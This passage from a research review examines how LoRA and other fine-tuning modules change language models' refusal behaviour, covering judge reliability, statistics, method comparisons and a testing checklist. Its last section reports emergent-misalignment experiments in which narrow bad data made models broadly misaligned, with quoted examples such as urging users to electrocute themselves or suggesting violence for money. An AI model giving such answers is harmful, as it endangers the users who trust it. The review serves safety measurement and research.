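| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on human labels | 0.81 | 91.1% | 93.4% |
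| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 96.5% | 79.6% |
| WildGuard | 0.61 | 73.8% | 97.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.41 | 85.7% | 53.7% |
| Keyword matching | 0.37 | 74.5% | 65.9% |
| Perspective | 0.01 | 99.4% | 1.4% |

The fine-tuned Mistral had an advantage, since its training data included labelled replies to the same requests. Llama Guard 2 applies a different definition, so some of its apparent errors are policy differences. Perspective's score is near zero because it rates only toxicity.

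These error rates can hide a change in the model. If a judge recognises a share $s_f$ of fulfilments and $s_r$ of refusals, and the true fulfilment rate is $p$, it will report

$$s_f\,p + (1-s_r)(1-p).$$

Suppose fine-tuning doubles the true rate from 10% to 20%. Llama Guard 2 would measure a rise from 18.2% to 22.2%, and the fine-tuned Mistral a rise from 17.4% to 25.8%. Both judges would overstate the rate and understate the increase. This calculation assumes that each judge makes errors at the same rate before and after fine-tuning, which may be false if the style of the replies changes.

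High raw agreement between judges can also be misleading. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, had Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku label the same 35,005 replies as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. They agreed on 89.1%. But since most replies were refusals, chance alone would have produced about 71% agreement, and kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.62. Switching the judge from Llama to Claude raised the measured compliance rate on these replies from 5.6% to 8.3%.

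Agreement between judges varies widely across studies. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), three general-purpose judges all agreed on only about 22% of replies across fifteen benchmarks, some of which tested knowledge instead of safety. Two of the judges were small models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and Xie and colleagues had found that small models without special training judge refusals poorly. Specialised judges agreed much more often in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026). Three agreed with the main judge on 85% to 91% of compliance labels, and all four put the compliance rate between 1.96% and 2.82%.

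Even a single judge model can label the same reply differently when its instructions are reworded. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) gave the same Llama judge three differently worded instructions, and the judge's label was the same under all three for 75.1% of about 2.5 million replies. Reliability also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found language models generally poor at spotting unsafe financial advice and better at spotting violent content. Judges would therefore be least reliable on the content that a finance company fine-tuning a model most needs to check.

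### Eighty LoRA runs on harmless data

Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned hosts: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-4B and Qwen-3-8B. They trained LoRA modules on five benign datasets:

- Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers
- GSM8K, school maths problems with worked solutions
- Science10k, science questions answered with reasoning
- ARC, multiple-choice science questions answered with one letter
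- BoolQ, reading questions answered true or false.

For each host and dataset, the study used ranks of 16 and 64, and attached the module either to the query and value matrices or to all the linear layers, for a total of 80 runs. It saved the module after each of five epochs (passes through the data).

They then sent each model 1,840 unsafe prompts: the 440 from SORRY-Bench, 700 from the BeaverTails evaluation set, 500 clearly malicious ones selected from another part of BeaverTails, and the 200 from XSTest. Llama Guard 3 labelled the replies.

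Harmfulness generally rose in the first one or two epochs and then fell. By the fifth epoch, both 8-billion-parameter models were close to their starting levels, and only Llama-1B was more harmful on average. Task accuracy was usually highest at the end, so a developer would probably choose a late checkpoint. A study that stopped after one epoch could therefore report a loss of safety that is absent from the models many developers release. Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't know why safety recovers.

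The table shows the harmfulness rate for the most accurate LoRA checkpoint on each task.

| Host | Before training | GSM8K | Science10k | ARC | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | 9.39% | 11.23% | 10.76% | 10.65% | 17.14% |
| Llama-8B | 5.11% | 6.93% | 3.62% | 6.51% | 7.78% |
| Qwen-4B | 27.01% | 8.46% | 14.15% | 48.74% | 5.18% |
| Qwen-8B | 6.80% | 7.03% | 5.71% | 35.76% | 7.10% |

The two highest figures come from Qwen models trained on ARC. These modules had learned their task well, with Qwen-4B's accuracy on ARC rising from 78% to 87%. But the single-character replies described earlier came from a Qwen-4B model trained on ARC, so Llama Guard's errors may inflate the 48.74% figure. SORRY-Bench's definition would count such replies as refusals, so this model could look much more dangerous or much safer than its host, depending on the judge.

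Neither result would show whether the model still refuses harmful requests when it can give a full answer. The low 5.18% for Qwen-4B on BoolQ is also hard to interpret, because training on BoolQ encourages one-word replies too. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting safety prompts in the format of the fine-tuning task, which would be closer to how people will use the model.

The choice of prompts can also reverse a conclusion. After training on GSM8K, Llama-8B had a lower harmfulness rate than its host on SORRY-Bench but a higher one on the malicious BeaverTails prompts. This may be because SORRY-Bench includes many borderline requests for advice, and training on maths affects responses to those differently from responses to requests with clear harmful intent. A combined score hides this difference and mostly reflects BeaverTails, which supplies 1,200 of the 1,840 prompts.

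Benchmarks are more likely to agree when the change in safety is large. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) gave a model extra safety training and then fine-tuned it on 100 benign examples. The fine-tuning removed much of the added safety, as measured by each of HEx-PHI, WildChat and StrongREJECT.

### Chance in training and in sampling

Fraser and colleagues measured how much a safety score changes when only unimportant details of the experiment change. They trained QLoRA modules for Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on Alpaca and on Dolly, another general instruction dataset, using 14,624 examples from each. They repeated each run with five random seeds and saved the module after each of five epochs. With a control experiment, this gave them 150 checkpoints to test on SORRY-Bench.

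In the most extreme case, Llama after four epochs on Dolly fulfilled 73% of the harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. On 440 prompts, that is a difference of about 40 replies between modules trained on the same data with the same settings. Scores also varied across five tests of a single model at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and zero means greedy search. The variation was generally larger for fine-tuned models than for their hosts.

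Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average harmfulness of the Llama models but had no clear effect on the Mistral models. Even for Llama, the results for individual seeds overlapped so much that a researcher who ran only one seed could have concluded the opposite.

In the control experiment, Fraser and colleagues had Llama answer the questions in each dataset, then trained it on its own answers. The model was much less harmful than after training on the original answers. After one epoch on Dolly, it was slightly safer than before fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that most of the increase in harmfulness comes from the new content in the data, not from the process of fine-tuning itself.

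Fraser and colleagues call both hosts instruction-tuned, but they link to the raw pretrained versions. If they used those versions, fulfilment may have risen because the models learned to follow instructions, not because they lost a trained habit of refusing. Training a model on its own answers would then raise fulfilment less, because those answers would teach it less about following instructions. The findings about random variation don't depend on which versions they used, but the size of the rise is weak evidence of how fine-tuning affects an instruction-tuned host.

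The type of host may also help explain why harmfulness stayed high or kept rising with more epochs in these experiments, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw it fall. The judge is another possible reason. In the later study, Llama-1B's compliance rate rose overall between the first and fifth epochs while its harmfulness rate fell, so the direction of the trend depends on which rate is used.

Larsen studied randomness in four instruction-tuned models without fine-tuning them further. Each model answered 876 harmful prompts 20 times each, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one kind of label, depending on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, labels varied between seeds on 5.1% of prompts at temperature 0 and on 23.6% at temperature 1. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, which fits the idea that small shifts matter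 most for requests near the boundary between refusing and complying.

Greedy search often gives different replies to the same prompt, although it should give the same one every time. Qwen 2.5 7B gave identical text for all five seeds on only 17.6% of prompts, probably because of small rounding differences on the graphics processors. Some of the label changes came from the judge, Claude, which gave mixed labels for nine of the 154 Qwen prompts with five identical replies.

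Prompt formatting can matter even more. Instruction-tuned models are trained with special markers around the user's message, known as a chat template. Xie and colleagues found that leaving out the template raised fulfilment by 7 to 30 points for Llama 2 and Gemma models, but hardly affected Llama 3 models. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) notes that researchers often don't report such settings clearly. If a researcher tests the host without its template and the fine-tuned model with one, the difference between them may come entirely from the template.

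### How many prompts are enough

Even with a perfect judge and no randomness in the replies, a set of prompts is only a sample of the requests a model could receive. If a share $p$ of replies to $n$ prompts is safe, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 94% safe on the 330 HEx-PHI prompts, the margin is about 2.6 points. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 2,170 prompts.

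Results for single categories are much less certain. With 30 prompts in a category, one reply changes the result by 3.3 percentage points, and the margin of error for a result of 94% is 8.5 points, which puts the upper limit above 100%. The Wilson interval, which Larsen uses, stays between 0% and 100%. By that measure, a category with no harmful replies out of 30 could still have a true harmfulness rate of up to about 11%. Checking many categories also raises the risk of a false alarm. If nothing has changed and each of 11 independent comparisons has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 43%.

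For a before-and-after comparison, the number of replies that changed matters as well as the totals. Suppose a host gives 310 safe replies out of 330, and the same host with a module gives 297, a fall of 3.9 points. If the two tests had used different prompts, the margin on this fall would be 4.1 points, so it could be chance. With the same prompts, let $b$ be the number of replies that went from safe to unsafe and $c$ the number that went the other way. The fall is $(b-c)/n$, and its margin is

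$$\pm\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

If 15 replies became unsafe and 2 became safe, the margin of error is 2.4 points and the fall in safety is fairly clear. If 30 became unsafe and 17 became safe, the totals are the same but the margin of error is 4.0 points, so the evidence of a fall is much weaker.

Sampling several replies to each prompt reduces the effect of randomness in the replies but doesn't add new prompts, so five replies to each of 330 requests are not equivalent to 1,650 separate requests. Variation between training seeds needs a separate margin. If five modules trained with different seeds have harmfulness rates of 5%, 6%, 6%, 8% and 10%, their average is 7%, with a 95% margin of about 2.5 points. That margin doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of prompts.

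### A before-and-after check

A developer with an instruction-tuned host and a benign dataset could test a module as follows.

1. Decide in advance how large a rise in harmfulness would be acceptable. This guards against choosing a convenient limit after seeing the results.

2. Keep everything but the module the same in both tests, including the chat template, system prompt, numerical precision and length limit. Otherwise the set-up could cause a difference that looks like an effect of the module. Include the temperature that users will get, not just greedy search.

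3. Train the module with several seeds, preferably five, and collect at least three replies per prompt when sampling. This guards against a lucky or unlucky run. Larsen found that three replies gave the same majority label as five on 94.8% of prompts at temperature 1, while a single reply did so on 90.3%.

4. Measure performance on the intended task, and use that score to choose the checkpoint before looking at the safety results. This guards against calling a module safe when it has barely learned anything, and against picking whichever checkpoint happens to look safest.

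5. Use at least two sets of harmful prompts and report them separately. A change that appears in only one may reflect its particular mix of topics.

6. Check that the replies are coherent. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity. Since that can miss repetitive text, also count very short and duplicate replies. This catches models that answer every request with a letter.

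7. Use one judge for compliance and another for harmful content, and keep their versions and instructions fixed. This separates a model that refuses less often from one that gives more harmful answers, and makes it easier to notice when a judge fails.

8. Read every reply on which the judges disagree or the label changed, without knowing whether the module was on. Also read a random sample of replies that both judges called safe, to catch errors they share. If 100 such replies contain nothing harmful, the true share among them is probably below 4%.

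9. Run the 250 safe XSTest prompts before and after. This catches a module that lowers harmfulness by making the model refuse too much.

10. Report the number of replies that changed in each direction, with a margin of error. Conclude that the module preserved safety behaviour only if the upper end of that margin is below the limit from the first step. A small test can easily find no significant difference because it has too few prompts to detect one.

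HEx-PHI, SORRY-Bench and the safe half of XSTest contain 1,020 prompts in total. Three replies to each prompt from the host model and from each of five trained modules make 18,360 replies, about a quarter of the number Larsen collected.

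## Side-by-side comparisons of methods on safety

Most of the studies so far tested one kind of module at a time, using different hosts and data. To find out whether the method itself affects safety, researchers have to train several kinds of module on the same hosts and data, then send them all the same harmful requests. Taraghi and colleagues ran the largest comparison of this kind, and began by counting which methods people use.

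### Which modules people share

Taraghi and colleagues collected metadata for about 835,000 models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and retrieved valid configuration files for 49,982 modules. Of these, 48,007 (96%) were LoRA modules. Prompt tuning accounted for 640, prefix-tuning for 608, P-tuning for 448 and IA³ for 100. Qwen was the most common host family, with 13,421 modules. GPT-2, the host in many of the control experiments, was still fifth with 1,757.

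These are counts of uploads, so a module nobody downloads counts as much as a popular one. Still, a safety problem specific to LoRA would affect nearly every shared module, while one specific to prompt-based methods would affect about 3%.

The metadata often don't show what a module was trained to do, because uploaders can leave fields blank. The most common named dataset, a collection of labelled tweets, appeared in only 432 entries.

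### Four methods on four hosts

Taraghi and colleagues tested LoRA, IA³, prompt tuning and P-tuning on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They used the LoRA settings they had seen most often on Hugging Face, including a rank of 4, and left the other methods at their software defaults.

The training data came from two cleaned conversational datasets, UltraChat and UltraFeedback, with about 20,800 examples from each. There were six training settings:

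- supervised fine-tuning for one epoch on each dataset, at a learning rate of 0.00002
- supervised fine-tuning for five epochs on UltraFeedback, at 0.00002 and at 0.001
- DPO for five epochs on UltraFeedback, at the same two rates.

Technical problems prevented the team from using DPO on Gemma, which left 88 combinations of host model, method and setting. The team trained each combination three times, producing 264 models.

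Each model received the 330 HEx-PHI requests, and its safety score is the percentage of its replies that Llama Guard 2 labelled safe. Before training, Llama scored 93.9, Gemma 92.1, Qwen 83.9 and Mistral 55.2.

GPT-4o also rated each model's answers to 100 ordinary prompts, to check that the model could still hold a conversation. The analysis excluded 10 models that failed to run properly and 19 whose ratings had collapsed, leaving 235.

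### Large movements behind a small average

On average, safety fell by 2.58 points, which was not statistically significant, but the effect varied by method. IA³ raised safety slightly, while prompt tuning and P-tuning lowered it, and all three changes were significant. LoRA's average also rose, but not significantly (p = 0.059 against a threshold of 0.05), although the paper's summary reports significant gains for both adapter-based methods.

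IA³ had the most consistent results, with a standard deviation of 3.08 points, and P-tuning had the least consistent, at 10.88. In direct comparisons, IA³ was significantly safer than both prompt-based methods, and LoRA was significantly safer than P-tuning. The difference between LoRA and prompt tuning was not significant.

The change in safety also depended on the base model. Only Gemma's average safety fell significantly. Qwen became slightly safer, and Llama changed little under any method. Mistral varied most, with a standard deviation of 14.81 points. LoRA and IA³ often made Mistral safer, while P-tuning caused its largest falls in safety.

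Mistral's starting score gave it far more room to improve than the other hosts had, and a 20-point change on Mistral alone moves the four-host average by 5 points. Some of the apparent advantage of adapter-based methods therefore reflects safer behaviour that Mistral learned from the new data, not safety behaviour that the modules preserved. The drops in safety under P-tuning are harder to attribute to Mistral alone, because Gemma and Qwen also became less safe with it.

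Llama appears stable, but there is little evidence of this for prompt tuning. Of the 18 prompt-tuned Llama models, 13 were excluded for poor conversation and at least two more failed to run. That left at most three, too few to show that prompt tuning is safe on Llama.

The dataset, number of epochs and learning rate had little overall effect on safety. Results varied less with DPO than with supervised fine-tuning (a standard deviation of 3.45 versus 9.85), but DPO was not clearly safer.

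### Which requests changed

Safety changed significantly in five of the eleven hazard categories, falling for child abuse content, fraud, adult content and privacy violations, and rising for malware. P-tuning lowered the average score in all eleven categories and prompt tuning lowered it in seven, while LoRA and IA³ each raised it in six.

Starting scores explain part of this pattern. On child abuse content, three hosts scored 100 and the fourth scored 93, which left little or no room to rise. Mistral started at 13 on malware, so its score had little room to fall. The fraud results are more informative because the hosts averaged 68 before training and could have moved either way. Each category has only 30 prompts, but averaging over many models makes these results more reliable than a single model's category score.

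To see whether the problem was specific to conversational data, Taraghi and colleagues trained another 96 models on CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming instructions and answers. Safety again fell significantly compared with the hosts, and the prompt-based methods again had the largest losses. The safety of these models did not differ significantly from that of models trained on conversations with matching settings. The team didn't exclude incoherent models here, because their test of conversation wasn't suited to code.

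The study also measured social bias with about 15,900 multiple-choice questions. In one, a boy and a girl stay after a maths class to talk to the teacher, and the model has to say who is bad at maths. When the text doesn't give the answer, the correct choice is "unknown". Accuracy on these ambiguous questions fell significantly with LoRA, prompt tuning and P-tuning, but not with IA³. Safety and fairness didn't always change together. Llama kept its safety score but lost accuracy on the bias questions, while Qwen's accuracy on them held up best.

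### Weaker refusals or damaged models?

A soft prompt that damages a model's general competence could lower its safety score without specifically weakening its refusals, so Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that safety scores need to be read alongside capability.

There is some evidence that prompt-based methods damage conversational ability. All 13 Llama models excluded for poor conversation used prompt tuning, and four of the other six excluded models were Gemma models with P-tuning. Among the remaining models, those with prompt-based modules tended to be less safe when they were also worse at conversation. This link was weaker or reversed for adapter-based methods, especially IA³.

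For one training setting (five epochs of supervised fine-tuning at the lower learning rate), Taraghi and colleagues also reported how many replies Llama Guard 2 marked unsafe across all twelve models for each method, including the incoherent models that their main analysis leaves out. The average unsafe rate rose from 18.7% for the four host models before training to 28.8% after prompt tuning, a safety loss of about 10 points. Without the incoherent models, the loss is 6.3 points, which suggests that they account for more than a third of the loss from prompt tuning. For P-tuning, the loss is about 15 points with or without the incoherent models, so they do not explain it.

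A second judge, GPT-4.1, labelled the same replies under instructions to mark one unsafe only if it gave meaningful help with something harmful, so the results weren't simply due to gibberish that confused the first judge. GPT-4.1 marked 28.5% of replies unsafe for prompt tuning and 32.5% for P-tuning, compared with 15.8% for LoRA and 21.1% for IA³. Both judges ranked the methods in the same order.

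In the same training setting, the team varied the size of each module. The table shows the average change in safety score, in points.

| Method | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA (rank 4, 8 or 16) | +4.9 | +6.1 | +7.1 |
| Prompt tuning (20, 50 or 100 vectors) | −6.3 | −8.2 | −13.2 |
| P-tuning (20, 50 or 100 vectors) | −15.3 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Taraghi and colleagues conclude that these settings change the size of the effects without reversing the general pattern. That is true of LoRA and prompt tuning, but P-tuning went from the largest loss in the table to a small gain when they used 50 vectors instead of 20. With 50, it did slightly better than IA³, which gained 1.0 point. Each average covers only four hosts, and the differences between the P-tuning settings were not statistically significant. Even so, the main study used only 20 vectors, so its poor result for P-tuning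 may be due more to that setting than to the method.

They attribute the difference between the two families to prompt-based methods changing the model's input more directly, which may bypass its safeguards. But they did not test this, and the modules' initialisation could also explain the difference. LoRA and IA³ modules initially have no effect on the model, but a soft prompt's twenty extra vectors change the input even before training. If the learning rate is too low to train either kind of module properly, a LoRA or IA³ module will leave the model almost unchanged, while a soft prompt will still disturb it.

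Some of the IA³ results fit this account. In the setting just described, the average changes in both accuracy measures and both bias measures were zero to three decimal places. A module that had learned much would be unlikely to leave all four so close to their starting values. IA³ may therefore have been steady partly because its modules had barely learned anything, at least at the lower learning rate.

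Prompt tuning probably does some of its harm by making the model less competent, but the evidence does not show that this explains all the harm from prompt-based methods. To tell whether refusals weaken because of the method itself or because of a poor setup, researchers would need to test soft prompts that had clearly learned their task.

### An older comparison with full fine-tuning

Taraghi and colleagues did not fully fine-tune any models, so their results can't show whether training a module is safer than updating all the weights on the same data. Qi and colleagues made that comparison in an appendix to their 2023 paper. They removed 1,902 safety-related examples from Alpaca and trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on the rest for one epoch.

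The paper compares full fine-tuning with LoRA, prefix-tuning and LLaMA-Adapter. Despite its name, LLaMA-Adapter resembles prefix-tuning. It adds trained vectors to the attention step in the upper layers, with a gate that starts at zero so that they have no effect at first. The table gives the harmfulness rates and includes two runs of full fine-tuning from elsewhere in the paper.

| Method | Learning rate | Batch size | Harmfulness rate |
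|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00002 | 128 | 16.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00002 | 16 | 23.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00005 | 16 | 46.4% |
| LoRA | 0.0001 | 16 | 25.2% |
| LLaMA-Adapter | 0.01 | 16 | 26.4% |
| Prefix-tuning | 0.01 | 16 | 24.8% |

The appendix lists only the first of the three full fine-tuning results beside the modules, which makes all three modules look less safe than full fine-tuning. But that run used a batch size of 128, so the model processed 128 examples before each update. The modules used batches of 16, so they received about eight times as many updates in one epoch, roughly 3,100 instead of 390.

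With the same batch size as the modules, full fine-tuning had a harmfulness rate of 23.6%. This shrank the gap to LoRA from 9.1 points to 1.6, or about five replies out of 330. Raising its learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 then had a far larger effect than any choice of method in the table. On this host and dataset, there is little sign that freezing the weights made the model safer or less safe.

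When the training data were themselves harmful, prefix-tuning changed the model least of the four methods.

### Why the prompt-based results seem to conflict

In the older study, prefix-tuning was about as safe as LoRA. In the newer one, the prompt-based methods were clearly worse. Both results can be right, because Taraghi and colleagues left prefix-tuning out of the newer study, as their software did not support it for some of the base models. A full prefix did much better than input-only vectors in the table-to-text experiments, so there is no strong reason to expect the two methods to affect safety in the same way.

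This omission matters more for controlled text generation than one might expect from the small number of shared prefixes, because many of the best-performing control methods use prefixes. The comparison by Qi and colleagues gives only one benign-data result for a prefix, from a single host.

The learning rates also differed. Qi and colleagues trained their prefix at 0.01, while the newer study used rates of 0.00002 and 0.001. A prefix trained at 0.01 had a much better chance of learning its task than a soft prompt trained at 0.00002.

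LoRA's results differ even more between the two studies. It raised Llama 2's harmfulness rate from 0.3% to 25.2%, yet Llama 3 stayed close to its original safety score. The models had different safety training, and the fine-tuning data may also matter. Without its safety-related examples, Alpaca contains almost only compliant replies, while UltraChat's ChatGPT-generated dialogues may include some cautious answers. One study also counted only replies with the worst score on a five-point scale, while the other counted every reply labelled unsafe.

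LoRA can be less safe than full fine-tuning. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5 trained on narrow, bad data misbehaved broadly after LoRA but hardly at all after full fine-tuning.

### When the learning rate decides the winner

Comparisons between methods are fair only if each method has a suitable learning rate. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri et al., 2026) measured how much this can matter by training a 400-million-parameter model to label users' prompts as safe or unsafe. The model was an encoder, which reads a whole text at once and classifies it instead of writing a continuation.

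The first comparison used conventional learning rates, 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning, with 15 random seeds for each. Accuracy, averaged across safe and unsafe prompts, was 84.63% for full fine-tuning and 82.57% for LoRA. A typical paper might have reported only this 2.06-point advantage for full fine-tuning.

The study then tried six learning rates for each method and chose the best using separate validation data. For both methods, the best rate was a quarter of the conventional one. At these rates, LoRA scored 84.45% on the repeated test and full fine-tuning scored 84.07%. The difference was now 0.37 points in LoRA's favour, within the 2-point margin for equivalence set in advance.

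Most of the change came from LoRA, which was much more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning. At five times the conventional rate, LoRA's validation accuracy dropped to 68.0%, while full fine-tuning still reached 83.2%. The better rate also reduced LoRA's standard deviation between seeds from 1.99 points to 0.65.

This experiment tests how accurately a small classifier recognises unsafe prompts, not whether a chat model keeps refusing them. Alderete and colleagues searched for better learning rates only on the encoder. On a matching model that generates text, full fine-tuning scored 2.7 to 2.8 points higher when both methods learned only the label. It is unknown whether tuning the learning rates would close that gap.

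The same problem could easily affect safety comparisons. Taraghi and colleagues tested all four methods at the same two learning rates, but methods that train such different numbers of parameters probably have different ideal rates. They found no overall difference in safety between the two rates, which is somewhat reassuring. But that test pooled the methods, so a higher rate could have made one method safer and another less safe without changing the average.

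Variation between runs can also depend on the learning rate, as it did for LoRA in the classifier experiment. The ranking of methods by consistency across runs is therefore no more reliable than the ranking by average safety. A better comparison would first tune the learning rate for each method.

### Small hosts in specialist fields

Developers often want a module for a particular profession and may choose a small host to save money. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) trained QLoRA modules for healthcare, law and finance on three instruction-tuned hosts with 1.1 to 2.6 billion parameters, then sent each model 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. A reply counted as a refusal if it contained one of 24 typical refusal phrases. The table shows the share of requests that the models did not refuse, averaged over three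 seeds.

| Instruction-tuned host | Before training | Healthcare | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 1.5% | 11.8% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5% | 13.3% | 10.2% | 11.2% |
| TinyLlama 1B | 100% | 97.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

TinyLlama refused nothing to begin with, so its refusal rate could not fall. On the other two models, the non-refusal rate rose in all six cases, by an average of 3.8 points. Including a second set of modules, trained on deliberately misleading versions of the same data, lowers the average rise to 3.3 points.

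Non-refusal rose most for Gemma on healthcare, where the training data consisted of multiple-choice and yes/no/maybe questions. Such training may lead to very short replies, like those seen after training on ARC, and these would count as non-refusals here. But the legal data also included many multiple-choice questions, and non-refusal rose by less than two points there, so the answer format can't fully explain the increase.

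The first version of this study reported that legal training had raised Llama's non-refusal rate to 70%. The model had refused most of the requests, but it wrote phrases such as "I can't" with curly apostrophes, and the scoring program recognised only straight ones. After Paramkusham corrected the program and rescored the same replies, the rate was 10.2%.

The study tested only QLoRA modules, with no fully fine-tuned models for comparison, so it can't show whether QLoRA contributed to the increases. It does add evidence that the host model matters, and that modules trained for different fields can affect the same host differently.

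Fine-tuning also changed truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common false beliefs, Gemma's score fell from 0.53 to 0.46 after healthcare training, while Llama's rose slightly after training on law or finance. A developer who checked only refusals would miss a loss of accuracy, which could matter more to users of a medical model than a change in refusals.

### Has anyone audited the public modules?

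In all of these experiments, the researchers trained the modules themselves. There appears to be no published audit of how a representative sample of publicly shared modules affects refusal, even though Hugging Face hosts tens of thousands of them.

Aharon and colleagues came closest to a representative sample, but they checked modules for technical suitability, not safety. They searched Hugging Face for LoRA modules for two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3, and sampled 40 results for each. A module passed if it named that exact model as its host and changed the weights more than negligibly. Only six of the 80 passed, all for Llama.

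Most failures involved a mismatched host model. Of the 62 modules that loaded successfully, 41 were labelled for a different host, and another 11 made almost no change to the weights. The result means that someone who picks a module from the search results could easily attach it to the wrong model. It doesn't mean that over 90% of public modules are defective, because many of the 41 would work properly on the host they were made for.

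Both problems would complicate a safety audit. A module that does almost nothing would pass any test that compares refusals before and after it is added, and a sample containing many such modules would make public modules look safer than they are. A module on the wrong host model may behave differently from the version its developer tested. Aharon and colleagues added a module made for Llama 3 to a merge of four others on Llama 3.1. Accuracy on school maths problems fell from 61.5% to 38.1%, although a comparison of outputs on ten short prompts had shown nothing unusual.

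The audit in *Safety Direction Adapter* measures safety on a small, deliberately varied selection of 14 public models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, including the original hosts. Some contain LoRA modules, while others result from different kinds of training or direct edits to the weights. The selection also includes models that someone had intentionally made unsafe.

In the Llama group, the average safety score was 4.9 points below the instruction-tuned host's. One of the eight models in that average is the raw pretrained Llama, which never had the host's safety training. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points, and individual results range from a loss of 14.2 to a gain of 6.2. The Qwen group showed no average loss.

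These figures can't be used to estimate the risk from a typical public module. That would require a random sample of working modules, each tested on the base model it was made for, with and without the module. Auditors would also need to separate modules trained for ordinary purposes from those meant to weaken refusals, which is difficult when many uploaders don't say what data they used.

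## Experiments in which narrow training data changes behaviour broadly

Training a module on one subject can change a model's answers on many others, so the subject of the training data can be a poor guide to what the module does. The clearest cases come from data that are bad in one narrow way. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, with no mention of the security flaws. Afterwards, the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions answers that told users to electrocute themselves or suggested violence as a way to make money quickly. Researchers call this broad effect of narrow training emergent misalignment.

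In many of these experiments, the researchers froze the base model's weights and trained only a LoRA module, so the results show how much a small module can change a model. The experiments all use deliberately bad data, so they aren't evidence of what benign fine-tuning usually does.

### From insecure code to rank-1 modules

Most studies use the same short test. The model answers eight open-ended questions many times each. One is about what it would do as world leader, and in another the user just says they are bored. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish. The questions are harmless, so the test doesn't measure whether the model refuses harmful requests.

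*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt) gives Betley and colleagues' misalignment rates as about 20% for GPT-4o, about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The Qwen model's original weights were frozen, and a rank-32 LoRA module was added. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the Qwen experiment, 6.6% of coherent answers were misaligned, and the margin of error included the original 4.7%.

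Turner and colleagues (2025) then built "model organisms", simple cases that are easier to study, by replacing the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, notes that researchers have since found the effect in models with only 0.5 billion parameters, and with a single rank-1 LoRA module. In Saxena's own tests, instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B gave misaligned answers 9.5% to 23.5% of the time when fitted with rank-32 modules trained on bad medical advice.

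A rank-1 module can still have a strong effect if its update is scaled up. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) followed Turner and colleagues' set-up and used a scaling constant $\alpha$ of 256 for the rank-1 module and 64 for a rank-32 module. After the usual division by the rank, the multipliers are 256 and 2. The rank-1 result therefore shows that one direction is enough to change behaviour broadly, but it doesn't show that a weakly scaled update would be enough.

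Drake and Eberstadt varied the rank while training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code.

| LoRA rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

The smallest module did the most broad damage, and full fine-tuning did almost none (0.3%). The differences between neighbouring ranks are uncertain, since other rank-32 runs averaged 3.4%. But the overall trend contradicts the idea that a smaller module always keeps a model closer to its original behaviour.

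A higher rank is not a reliable safeguard. On the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, misalignment from insecure code stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter version on bad medical advice, it gave misaligned answers about 22% of the time. Whether LoRA is riskier than full fine-tuning depends on the data and the model being fine-tuned.

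### Why a change of character may be easier to learn

If every training example is a medical question with a harmful answer, a model could learn to give harmful advice only about medicine or in general. Both rules fit the examples, because no example shows a good answer on another subject. The general rule is simpler, since the model doesn't have to detect the subject first.

The same argument applies to the rank-1 update $b\,(a \cdot x)$. To follow the narrow rule, $a$ must respond only to medical text, while under the general rule it can respond to something that all inputs share. According to Drake and Eberstadt, Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that the broadly misaligned solution has the lower training loss.

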